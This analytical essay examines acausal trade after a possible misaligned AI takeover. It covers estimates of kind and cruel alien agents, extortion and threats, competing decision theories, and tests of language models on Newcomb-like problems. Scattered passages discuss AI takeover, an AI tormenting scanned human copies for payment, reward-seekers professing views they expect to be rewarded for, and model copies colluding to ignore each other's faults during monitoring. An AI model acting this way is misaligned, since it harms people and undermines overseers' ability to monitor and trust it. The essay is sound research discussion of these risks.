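Trade looks less favourable if the model includes futures in which humans keep control of their AIs. Greenblatt puts the chance of a misaligned AI takeover at about 35%. Rescue is useful only after a takeover, so including the other futures lowers the chance of an effective payment from 20% to 7%. But distant agents can take hostages to extort a humane civilization whether or not humans here have lost control. If the chance of harm stays at 1% in every future, the expected effect falls to +0.02 with damage of 5 and to zero with damage of 7. This estimate leaves out what a successful humanity could gain by exchanging goods with distant civilizations, which might be worth much more than a rescue.

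### How common kind and cruel values are

Soares's essay, which Rob Bensinger expanded from a shorter draft, gives unusually explicit guesses about what powerful agents would do. Soares imagines that a random alien species that has solved its own alignment problem takes over humanity's reachable universe, and gives odds for how good the result would be. He judges this by human values, but of a broad-minded kind that welcomes strange forms of life. He does the same for a misaligned AI that humans have built. Converted to percentages, his odds are:

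| Outcome | Aliens in control | Misaligned AI in control |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% of the potential value | 1% | under 0.5% |
| Worse, but at least as good as a universe full of splendid human civilizations | 1% | under 0.5% |
| Worse, but at least as good as a universe full of fairly happy people like those of 2022 | 43% | under 0.5% |
| Worse, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 22% | 10% |
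| The same, with little or no conscious experience | 27% | 90% |
| Worse than an empty universe | 5% | under 0.5% |
| About as bad as physically possible | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |

Soares calls these "ass numbers" and says they are very rough and unstable. He also wildly guesses that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If every species or AI ends up with the same amount of territory, about 30% of all territory will belong to agents who make it good by this standard, about 4% to agents who make it worse than nothing, and the remaining 66% to agents who do neither. On these figures, most of these agents are indifferent to what humans care about, and the good ones outnumber the bad ones by about eight to one.

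Soares gives less than a 0.5% chance to a universe that is about as bad as possible. Greenblatt's 1/200 is also 0.5%, but it is a share of resources, so the two estimates needn't conflict. Agents who carried out threats could devote small parts of many otherwise ordinary universes to suffering without making any of them as bad as possible overall.

These odds describe what agents would do with their own territory, not what they would trade for in somebody else's. A species could fill its galaxies with wonderful art and feel nothing for strangers. Soares's best guess is that most aliens would not be happy to find humans. He expects many grudging trading partners who would kill humans if humans were weaker, and fewer friends. The 30% is therefore probably higher than the share of agents that would trade for a rescue. The 4% may also be higher than the share that would trade for cruelty, since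 a species could make its own territory terrible without caring what happens to anyone elsewhere.

Many advanced aliens may not be conscious. Soares puts the odds that lots of advanced alien species are conscious at 1:2 or 1:3, and he thinks there is perhaps a one-in-four chance that his ideas on this contain huge mistakes. He thinks both the best and the worst outcomes are likely to come from conscious aliens, because a species that evolved consciousness is much more likely to have goals that involve it. If he is right, many of the agents in the middle of his table would have no interest in trading for human happiness or human suffering.

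There is very little evidence for any of this. Soares expects conscious aliens who are sadists to be fairly rare, but he notes that humans are a precedent for sadism and that it is hard to be confident with a sample of one. He theorizes that humans also care about strangers because our ancestors depended on people outside their families and weren't clever enough to calculate exactly what each act of kindness would gain them, and that evolution then had too little time to narrow their concern again. No one knows how often other species have a history like that.

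Yudkowsky seems to think kindness is much rarer. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* paraphrases him as arguing that human kindness depended on so many accidents that aliens are somewhat unlikely to have developed it, and that AIs trained by current methods almost certainly won't. The commenter suggested perhaps 5% for aliens. That estimate concerns caring about weaker creatures, while Soares's 46% for the best three outcomes concerns how good an alien universe would be. But anyone who used 5% for kind aliens and Soares's 5% for aliens who make a universe worse than nothing would put the ratio between them at about one to one instead of eight to one.

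Even perfect knowledge of every species might not settle how common their values are. If there are infinitely many universes, their inhabitants have to decide how much weight to give each one before they can say what share of agents is kind. Shlegeris thinks the choice of weights is partly a matter of preference, like morality. He reports that Yudkowsky disagrees and thinks some universes really do have more reality than others. Two agents who weight universes differently could expect different offers from the same population.

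The kind civilizations that might offer something in return for a rescue are also the ones an extortionist can target. If their number doubled and nothing else changed, an effective offer and an effective threat could both become more likely. Whether humans would benefit then depends on how well kind civilizations resist threats.

Advanced agents could have much better evidence than humans do if they simulate other civilizations to learn about possible partners. Greenblatt points out that they would have reason to simulate even civilizations certain to lose control, since a civilization's early history might determine what the resulting AIs wanted.

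### Whether anyone wants humans in particular

A kind agent may prefer to help people who are easier to reach, but Soares himself gives an example of decent agents trading to protect particular strangers. He imagines that humanity's descendants share a border with ant-people who are about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a less advanced species inside the ant-people's territory. He says the humans should obviously trade for the Fuzzies' rights, and shouldn't become less compassionate as a compromise with the ant-people.

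This deal would be causal, because the humans could talk to the ant-people and check that the Fuzzies were safe. A paperclipper in another universe is harder to deal with, and far more species need help across other universes than along any border. Still, the example suggests that the future humanity Soares hopes for would care about specific victims as well as total flourishing. This is some reason to think a species with similar values would at least consider giving up resources to save humans.

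Caring about humans isn't enough if the buyer has its own idea of what they should be like. A comment on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* distinguishes caring a little about what actual cows want from liking how cows look. Improved cow-shaped objects could better satisfy someone who only likes how cows look. An alien with tastes about humans could offer a paperclipper something in return for human-shaped decorations. By contrast, an alien that wanted weaker creatures to get what they want could trade for human survival without having any particular taste for humans.

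Soares thinks aliens whose goals overlap with ours could be either better or worse for us than aliens whose goals have nothing in common with ours. An agent with no concept of pleasure or pain would rarely trade for either. One that cares about conscious experience might want to protect humans, or might want something horrible done to them. He guesses that the overlap is good on balance.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt finds it unclear why anyone would care about harming this particular group of powerless humans, except as part of a threat. The AI might make the threat for itself or carry it out for another agent in exchange for something. Doubts about whether distant agents want humans in particular are therefore a reason to expect fewer trades for cruelty to humans, but a much weaker reason to rule out threats, since an extortionist needs only a target who cares about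 humans.

Kind civilizations also have a reason to leave the trade to one another. If a thousand civilizations would be glad to know that humans had survived, each would prefer that one of the other 999 gave up the planets in exchange. A commenter on *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* raised a similar problem. No civilization can simulate all the others, so each may be tempted to benefit from trade without doing its share, and the system could break down.

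The post's reply is that if every civilization simulated a million others, each would also be simulated about a million times. Each could then give only to civilizations it had seen being generous to the ones they simulated. The post leaves open whether civilizations could get this arrangement started. An extortionist has less of a free-riding problem, because it receives whatever its victim gives up.

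### What a rescue costs, and what harm costs

The difference between the resources needed to rescue people and those needed to harm copies of them could easily decide whether trade is good or bad for humans. In the starting example, trade becomes bad for humans when the damage passes 20. If one copy's misery is as bad as one person's survival is good, a cruel trading partner could reach damage of 20 by having the AI run 20 miserable copies of everyone. At Greenblatt's rate of about a trillionth of the AI's resources for one copy of everyone, this would take 20 trillionths, a fiftieth of the billionth he gives as an upper limit for preserving Earth.

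Kind buyers could have happy copies made with as few resources as suffering ones. But buyers who want the people now on Earth to go on living there need a living planet, and they can save no more people than it now holds. A cruel buyer who doesn't care which minds suffer can keep adding copies, so the harm in the model could be far greater than the benefit even if cruel buyers were rare and had few resources.

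The estimate of what an AI would give up by sparing Earth rests on comparatively good evidence, since it depends mainly on how fast galaxies move out of reach while the AI delays its expansion. The estimate of the resources needed to make digital people is much less certain. Nobody has made one, and Greenblatt allows that the share of resources needed could be well below a trillionth, depending on how the AI's industry develops. He called his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. If the estimate for each copy is off by a factor of a thousand, then the estimate of how much misery a given amount of resources could create is off by the same factor.

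### When buyers want opposite things

Kind and cruel bids cancel out, leaving humans roughly where they started, only if the cruel side rewards the AI for what it would have done anyway. Suppose a paperclipper must give up one planet to spare Earth, and expects three planets for sparing people and three for letting them die. It gains nothing by sparing them, so it takes Earth apart and kills everyone, as it would have done without any bids. A bid to have humans killed doesn't even have to match a bid to save them. In this example, anything above two planets would be enough, because the AI gains only two by sparing people.

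Few agents have an obvious reason to offer an AI resources for causing human extinction. An agent that wanted humans to suffer would offer resources for something the AI wouldn't otherwise do, and its offer would compete with offers to spare people. For example, if the AI expects two planets for sparing people, it gains one after giving up Earth. A cruel agent offers 1.1 planets, on average, if the AI instead scans everyone and torments the copies, which takes almost none of the AI's resources. The AI accepts the cruel offer because it gains more, even though the offer is only slightly more than half as large as the one for sparing people.

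If the cruel buyer doesn't mind the original people living on, the AI can accept both offers. To stop the AI from harming any copies, the kind civilization would have to offer more than 2.1 planets, to cover Earth and the 1.1 planets the AI would turn down. The cruel bid would then have doubled the offer needed for a rescue, even though nobody was hurt.

The two buyers could do better by making a deal with each other. If the kind civilization gave the cruel one half a planet to withdraw its bid, it could then save the people by giving the AI just over one planet. It would give up about 1.5 planets in total instead of 2.1, and the cruel civilization would gain half a planet instead of nothing. Advocates of ECL hope for this sort of compromise, though it also rewards agents who only pretend to be cruel.

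Other bids might be made with no intent to harm humans and still conflict with what they need. A commenter under Greenblatt's notes pointed out that if small motives can influence a powerful AI, they might also lead it to make the planet beautiful, maximize economic growth, cure cancer or save the ecosystem, even if that killed everyone. The same applies to distant agents, many of which might want something done with Earth that has nothing to do with people. Greenblatt answered that an AI could keep humans alive using few resources while doing something that destroyed the planet. If people had shelter elsewhere, they might lose their home to such bids but survive.

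How often kind bids would beat cruel ones in a direct contest depends on how much each side spends. By figures derived from Soares's guesses, kind agents control about eight times as much territory as cruel ones. If both sides spent the same small share of it on these purchases, the kind side would win almost every time. But where the AI could accept both bids, the same spending would make trade harmful on balance if a unit spent on cruelty did more than about eight times as much harm as a unit spent on kindness did good. If kind and cruel agents were equally common, cruelty would only need to do slightly more harm per unit than kindness did good.

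There is no evidence about how many bids would conflict, because that depends on the goals of agents nobody has met and on which things they consider the same. An alien who thinks a copy of a human is just as much a person as the original will regard tormenting copies as a breach of any deal to protect humans, while one who cares only about biological humans may not mind.

### How the choice of measure changes the sign

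The same probabilities can make trade look good or bad depending on whether one measures the survival of people now alive, the quality of the long-run future or the amount of suffering. In the starting example, the harm might consist entirely of misery inflicted on newly made copies. The expected effect is then +0.20 if only the survival of people now alive matters, however badly the AI treats the copies. If only suffering matters, saving lives counts for little, and the expected effect is about −0.05 with damage of 5 and −1 with damage of 100.

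A rescue counts for very little on the long-run measure. Soares puts one inhabited star system at about 10⁻²⁴ of what an AI could reach. If a unit of misery is as bad as a unit of flourishing is good, a 1% chance that trade leads the AI to spend a trillionth of its resources on misery would outweigh a certain rescue many billions of times over. In the podcast, Greenblatt guesses that factory farming on Earth is something like 10⁻⁴⁰ as bad as the universe could be. Shlegeris accepts that a future Earth with factory farms would matter very little to someone who adds up value across the whole universe, but he still finds that depressing.

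Trade could matter a great deal on this measure if it changed how agents use entire universes. Greenblatt said thinking about ECL had made him feel a bit better about the future. He also thinks acausal trade might recover some of the value lost under a paperclipper, and some of what humans would waste if they stayed in control. In the earlier compromise example, paperclippers gave up 1% of each of their universes. This is 10²² times as much as the single star system a rescue would save, and twice the share of resources Greenblatt expects to go to optimized suffering.

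## Whether AIs would trade this way, and whether people can influence it

A paperclipper would give up 1% of its universes only if it thought its choice had some bearing on what distant agents do. An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) wouldn't think so. It should keep its universes, because it would then have more paperclips whether or not a distant civilization makes any for it. *Timeless Decision Theory*, an early paper by Yudkowsky, calls this reasoning the dominance principle.

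How much trade this prevents depends on which side follows CDT. Suppose one powerful agent in ten is willing to trade acausally. If both sides have to be willing, only about one pair in a hundred can make a deal. Matolcsi's plan can work even on an AI that follows CDT, so only the civilization that rewards the AI has to be willing, and one pair in ten can make the deal.

An AI might also be unsure which decision theory is right. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, taking only the opaque box gains $999,000 if evidential decision theory (EDT) is right and loses $1,000 if CDT is. Someone who weighs these amounts by probability should take one box if they give EDT more than a 0.1% chance of being right. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal test of language models from early 2026, quotes a comment by Brian Tomasik that makes this point. By the same reasoning, an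 AI that was nearly certain of CDT might still trade if it thought billions of agents might choose as it does. A defender of CDT could object that the two theories define gains differently, so it makes no sense to add them up.

### What a CDT agent would change about itself

*Timeless Decision Theory* also argues that a CDT agent would often choose to imitate a different kind of agent if it could. For example, an AI that expected Newcomb's predictor to scan its code tomorrow would rewrite itself today to take one box, just as a person might cultivate that disposition in advance.

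The rewritten agent, which decision theorists sometimes call Son-of-CDT, would still take both boxes from a predictor who had scanned the AI yesterday. No signal from the AI will ever reach a civilization beyond the cosmic horizon, so that civilization is in the same position as that predictor, even if it makes its prediction a million years from now.

Some cooperation across the horizon would survive. For example, a CDT-following AI might send copies of itself to two galaxies that will drift out of contact. Each copy will care mostly about its own galaxy, but the original cares about both. Because the original causes what both copies do, it can program them to keep a bargain with each other, and they could do so forever without exchanging a signal. The copies would have no such reason to deal with a civilization that didn't share their origin, so this would not help humans who hope that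 distant strangers will bargain for human survival.

In *Acausal safety*, a proposal on the charitable funding website Manifund, Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen warn that an AI could get stuck with causal decision theory (CDT). They point out that a CDT-like agent approves of its own way of choosing and would want its successors to choose the same way, so greater intelligence might not lead it to another theory. It could also persuade people to accept its theory, since most know little about decision theory and can consult a language model more easily than an expert. But this is a risk only if the AI tries to preserve its theory. A philosopher who accepts CDT can give it up after hearing a better argument, and an AI might do the same.

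### Whether the alternatives make sense

An agent that follows logical decision theory (LDT) would be willing to trade, provided that there is a fact about what LDT recommends. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a blog post by a supporter of causal decision theory (CDT), argues that there usually is no such fact. An LDT agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output. Because that procedure is a mathematical function, the agent has to imagine that a mathematical truth is false and work out which other truths would change with it. The answer may seem obvious if the other party runs exactly the same procedure, but the post's author sees no answer if the other party is an alien AI that runs a vaguely similar one.

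Defenders of LDT reply that CDT has the same problem, because a CDT agent imagines acting differently while its decision procedure stays the same. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, whom the post quotes, denies this, saying that when a CDT agent considers taking one box, it considers a case in which its procedure recommends one box.

The obvious repair is for the agent to use ordinary probabilities to estimate how likely the alien AI is to cooperate, given that the agent's own procedure outputs "cooperate". But this turns LDT into a kind of EDT, which is supposed to give the wrong answer in the smoking lesion problem. Counting only correlations with other procedures doesn't help much, because the problem could include a machine that runs a procedure to check for the lesion and damages the health of anyone who has it. The output of that procedure would correlate with the choice to smoke.

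MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two systems are running the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator whose answers match an ordinary one's, except that the positive answers have a minus sign and the negative ones don't. If the sign means "minus" there, the calculator is working out something different from an ordinary one, but if it means "plus", the two are doing the same sum. The machinery alone doesn't determine which description is right, and an alien AI would be much harder to interpret than a calculator.

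These objections affect some kinds of trade more than others. FairBot acts on a proof about its opponent's actual code, so it doesn't need to consider impossible worlds. An EDT agent needs only a probability that the other agent will match its choice. It can therefore trade without contradiction with an alien AI that it thinks is 80% likely to match, however differently the two work. DiGiovanni doubts that unlike minds correlate strongly enough, which is a bigger obstacle for an EDT agent than any puzzle about logic.

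EDT is also vulnerable to a problem called XOR blackmail. Suppose a scandal that would cost an agent $150 million may be about to break, and a perfect predictor knows whether it will. She sends a letter demanding $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an EDT agent pays. If the chance of a scandal is 10%, an agent that pays loses $105 million on average, while one that refuses loses $15 million. An LDT agent refuses, as does an EDT agent that chose its policy before the letter came. Because the blackmailer must send a letter, simulators and neighbours could use this trick more easily than civilizations beyond the horizon.

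Choosing policies in advance can look absurd too. In MacAskill's example, a predictor has left two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. The predictor, who errs only once in 10²⁴ cases, put the bomb there because she predicted the agent would take the right one. The policy of taking the left box saves $100 almost every time, so an LDT agent takes it and burns unless it values its life at more than $10²⁶. A civilization that spends resources to rescue people in worlds it knows never existed is also following a policy that it knows can no longer benefit it. Anyone who thinks the LDT agent is plainly irrational should expect fewer rational agents to spend resources for that reason, though agents might still spend them on people who really exist elsewhere.

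The blog post's author knows of no academic decision theorist who accepts functional decision theory. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, the most popular answer to Newcomb's problem was to take both boxes, at about 39%. These opinions are evidence about which theory is right, but an AI's training might give it a theory that most philosophers reject.

### What language models say

In 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors published a dataset of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, reports that the dataset now has 407 capability questions, which have objectively correct answers (such as what CDT would recommend in a certain situation), and 130 attitude questions, which don't (such as whether to take one box). The 2024 language models that did better on the capability questions and on general tests of ability tended to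 give answers that favoured EDT.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes tests of the company's recent, much stronger models on the same dataset. More capable models again agreed more with EDT, and models also agreed with it more when they used more computation on each answer.

Mythos 5 seems to favour LDT over EDT when it thinks they disagree. The attitude questions don't measure this directly, because they score agreement only with CDT and EDT, and LDT usually recommends the same choice as EDT. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which the model explicitly worked out what functional decision theory or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90, the model concluded that the theory agreed with EDT, and it chose that answer every time. In the other 12, it concluded that the theory agreed with CDT instead, and it chose that answer in 10. No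 expert had checked whether the model was right about what functional decision theory recommends.

Informal tests fit this picture. The 2025 post *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that all the major models it tested endorsed taking only one box, and in early 2026 *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* found the same with seven newer models. Six of the seven also said they would smoke in the smoking lesion problem, as an LDT agent would, and the other declined to answer. When the tester reduced the $1,000,000 prize to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. The tester suspected that models that switched weren't reasoning from principle, but EDT would also recommend switching unless the predictor's accuracy was above 99.95%. DeepSeek had assumed an accuracy of 99%, which makes two boxes worth about $1,010 on average and one box about $991.

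### Why their conduct might differ

These answers are weak evidence about what an AI would do if it controlled a planet. In pilot results mentioned in the 2025 post, models cooperated with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma less often than they took one box in Newcomb's problem, although the two problems are very similar. Models may therefore have learned the accepted answers to famous puzzles without learning a general way of choosing. In one of Anthropic's transcripts, Mythos 5 recognized XOR blackmail from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they favour refusing, and identified the expected answer. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may partly explain its choice.

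Some questions also measure more than one thing. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on an earlier Claude model, describes a question about whether an assistant must warn a woman that her training program will make her AI behave more like a CDT agent. The model answered no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but the answer may simply reflect the view that the assistant had no duty to warn her.

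Training could also make an AI's actions differ from its stated opinions. Alex Mallen (2026) argues in *Reward-seekers will probably behave according to causal decision theory* that reinforcement learning, which makes some actions more common by rewarding them, tends to favour defection. But he notes that an AI that wants reward might still endorse evidential decision theory in a philosophical discussion if it expected a reward for saying so.

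The people who assign an AI's reward can also affect how it decides. *Approval-directed agency* (Oesterheld 2019) studies agents that try to get the highest score from an overseer. Suppose that, in Newcomb's problem, the overseer accepts EDT, sees only which boxes the agent takes, and scores that choice by how much money she expects it to bring. An agent that follows CDT but wants a high score will take one box. If she instead waits and scores the agent by the money it actually receives, the same agent will take both.

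A 2026 experiment, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, tested whether reinforcement learning could change a model's opinions as well as its actions. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese language model, played a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one cooperates, it loses 1 point and the other gains 2. If both cooperate with probability c, each scores c points on average, so the best shared policy is to cooperate every time.

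The training nevertheless rewarded defection. For each prompt, the researchers collected 16 answers, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, a cooperating answer scores about −0.07 and a defecting one about 1.07. Defecting answers therefore become more common, even though the copies get nothing once they all defect.

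After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct theory. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. The researchers designed the training to produce the effect with as few resources as possible. They think developers are very unlikely to train their products on direct copies of this game, and that other training might easily reverse the effect. For comparison, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each said it preferred functional decision theory 100 times out of 100.

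The leading models do not profess CDT by default, which makes it less urgent to steer AIs away from it. But the Kimi experiment shows that training can change a model's opinions about decision theory without explicitly teaching it a theory. Nobody has been able to test whether such opinions would survive if a model had to give up something as valuable to it as a galaxy.

### Waiting before making commitments

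Shlegeris's advice to think carefully before promising anything makes most sense to people who worry about threats and bad bargains and expect good deals to remain available later. Developers could apply it by telling AIs not to make irreversible commitments to distant agents until the AIs and their overseers understand acausal trade much better. The Manifund proposal includes the related idea of keeping aligned AIs from learning or revealing harmful information about acausal interactions.

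Waiting could backfire if developers taught an AI to dismiss distant agents instead of leaving the question open. Such an AI would act much like a CDT agent, and if it designed its successors before anyone reconsidered, it might pass that attitude on to them permanently. Developers may even train AIs towards CDT on purpose because it makes them easier to control. The Manifund researchers think this could be compatible with their aims if done only to particular AIs. An AI that avoids learning about threats might also miss generous offers, and a rival could commit first during the delay. Waiting also does not restrain a misaligned AI that has stopped taking instructions.

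### Shaping how AIs reason

The Manifund researchers want to act sooner. They propose writing training examples of good reasoning about decision theory and instructions for the people who rate models' answers, then persuading AI companies to use both. They want to reduce any tendency towards causal decision theory (CDT) that models pick up by accident in training, while leaving AIs and humans able to reflect on the subject later. They think humanity could lose all its resources if acausal interactions are handled badly, and could multiply the value it creates if they are handled well. Their plan also assumes that early training has lasting effects.

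They expect some benefit even if the AI is misaligned, because it might be better to distant civilizations that partly share human values. That would benefit the long-run future across many universes, but people on Earth would gain only if someone paid the AI to spare them, and an AI that trades more readily might also accept payment for hurting them. If the training doubled the chances of both effective payments and effective harm in the simple model used earlier, the expected effect would rise from +0.15 to +0.30 in the starting example. It would fall from −4.8 to −9.6 if threats and cruel buyers were a serious danger. An aligned AI would have more to gain from the training if it learned to refuse threats, but the developers may not know whether the AI they are training is aligned.

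The training could also cause problems on Earth long before any AI trades with aliens. Anthropic notes that AIs inclined towards EDT may cooperate better with their own copies, which could make it harder to use them to monitor one another. For example, a model checking a copy's work might ignore a fault because it expects the copy to do the same for it. The training might also change only what AIs say, not what they choose. The Kimi experiment found that rewarding certain choices changed the model's opinions, but it didn't show that teaching opinions changes choices. The Manifund researchers plan to test for such effects.

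Thomas Larsen, who helped fund the project, thought it somewhat likely that the team would make no progress. He also called the work "sign uncertain", meaning that progress might be harmful. He gave the money anyway because he trusted the researchers to be careful.

### Leaving it to successors

Others would focus on keeping control of AI and let wiser successors decide how to deal with distant agents. This assumes that humans will have successors who share their values, and that early mistakes won't bind those successors. Soares and Yudkowsky may hold a similar view. In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's podcast, Greenblatt said he had heard that the two think the quality of the future depends less on the path people take to it, as long as people avoid an AI takeover. If so, work on preventing a takeover would do more good than work on acausal trade.

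Leaving the choice of decision theory to our successors could go wrong if they are less free to choose than this view assumes. They might inherit an AI that already favours a certain theory, or rely on advisers that do. Oesterheld predicts on his page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, that AIs will increasingly advise people on important matters, including how to think about acausal trade. He and his colleagues are therefore trying to improve how well AIs reason about questions that no experiment can settle. Better reasoning would help successors whichever theory they chose, but it might also help a misaligned AI bargain against humans.

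AIs still need to improve as advisers on these questions. The best models can explain what each decision theory recommends, but they are less reliable at judging the arguments for and against those theories. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report that Fable 5 answers 98% of the capability questions about decision theory correctly. They also tested how well models judge arguments, using 1,461 objections to short texts on subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. Experts' ratings of these objections agreed much more with one another than with the models' ratings. They loosely estimate that in about a year, models will begin to approach the limit of what this test can measure.
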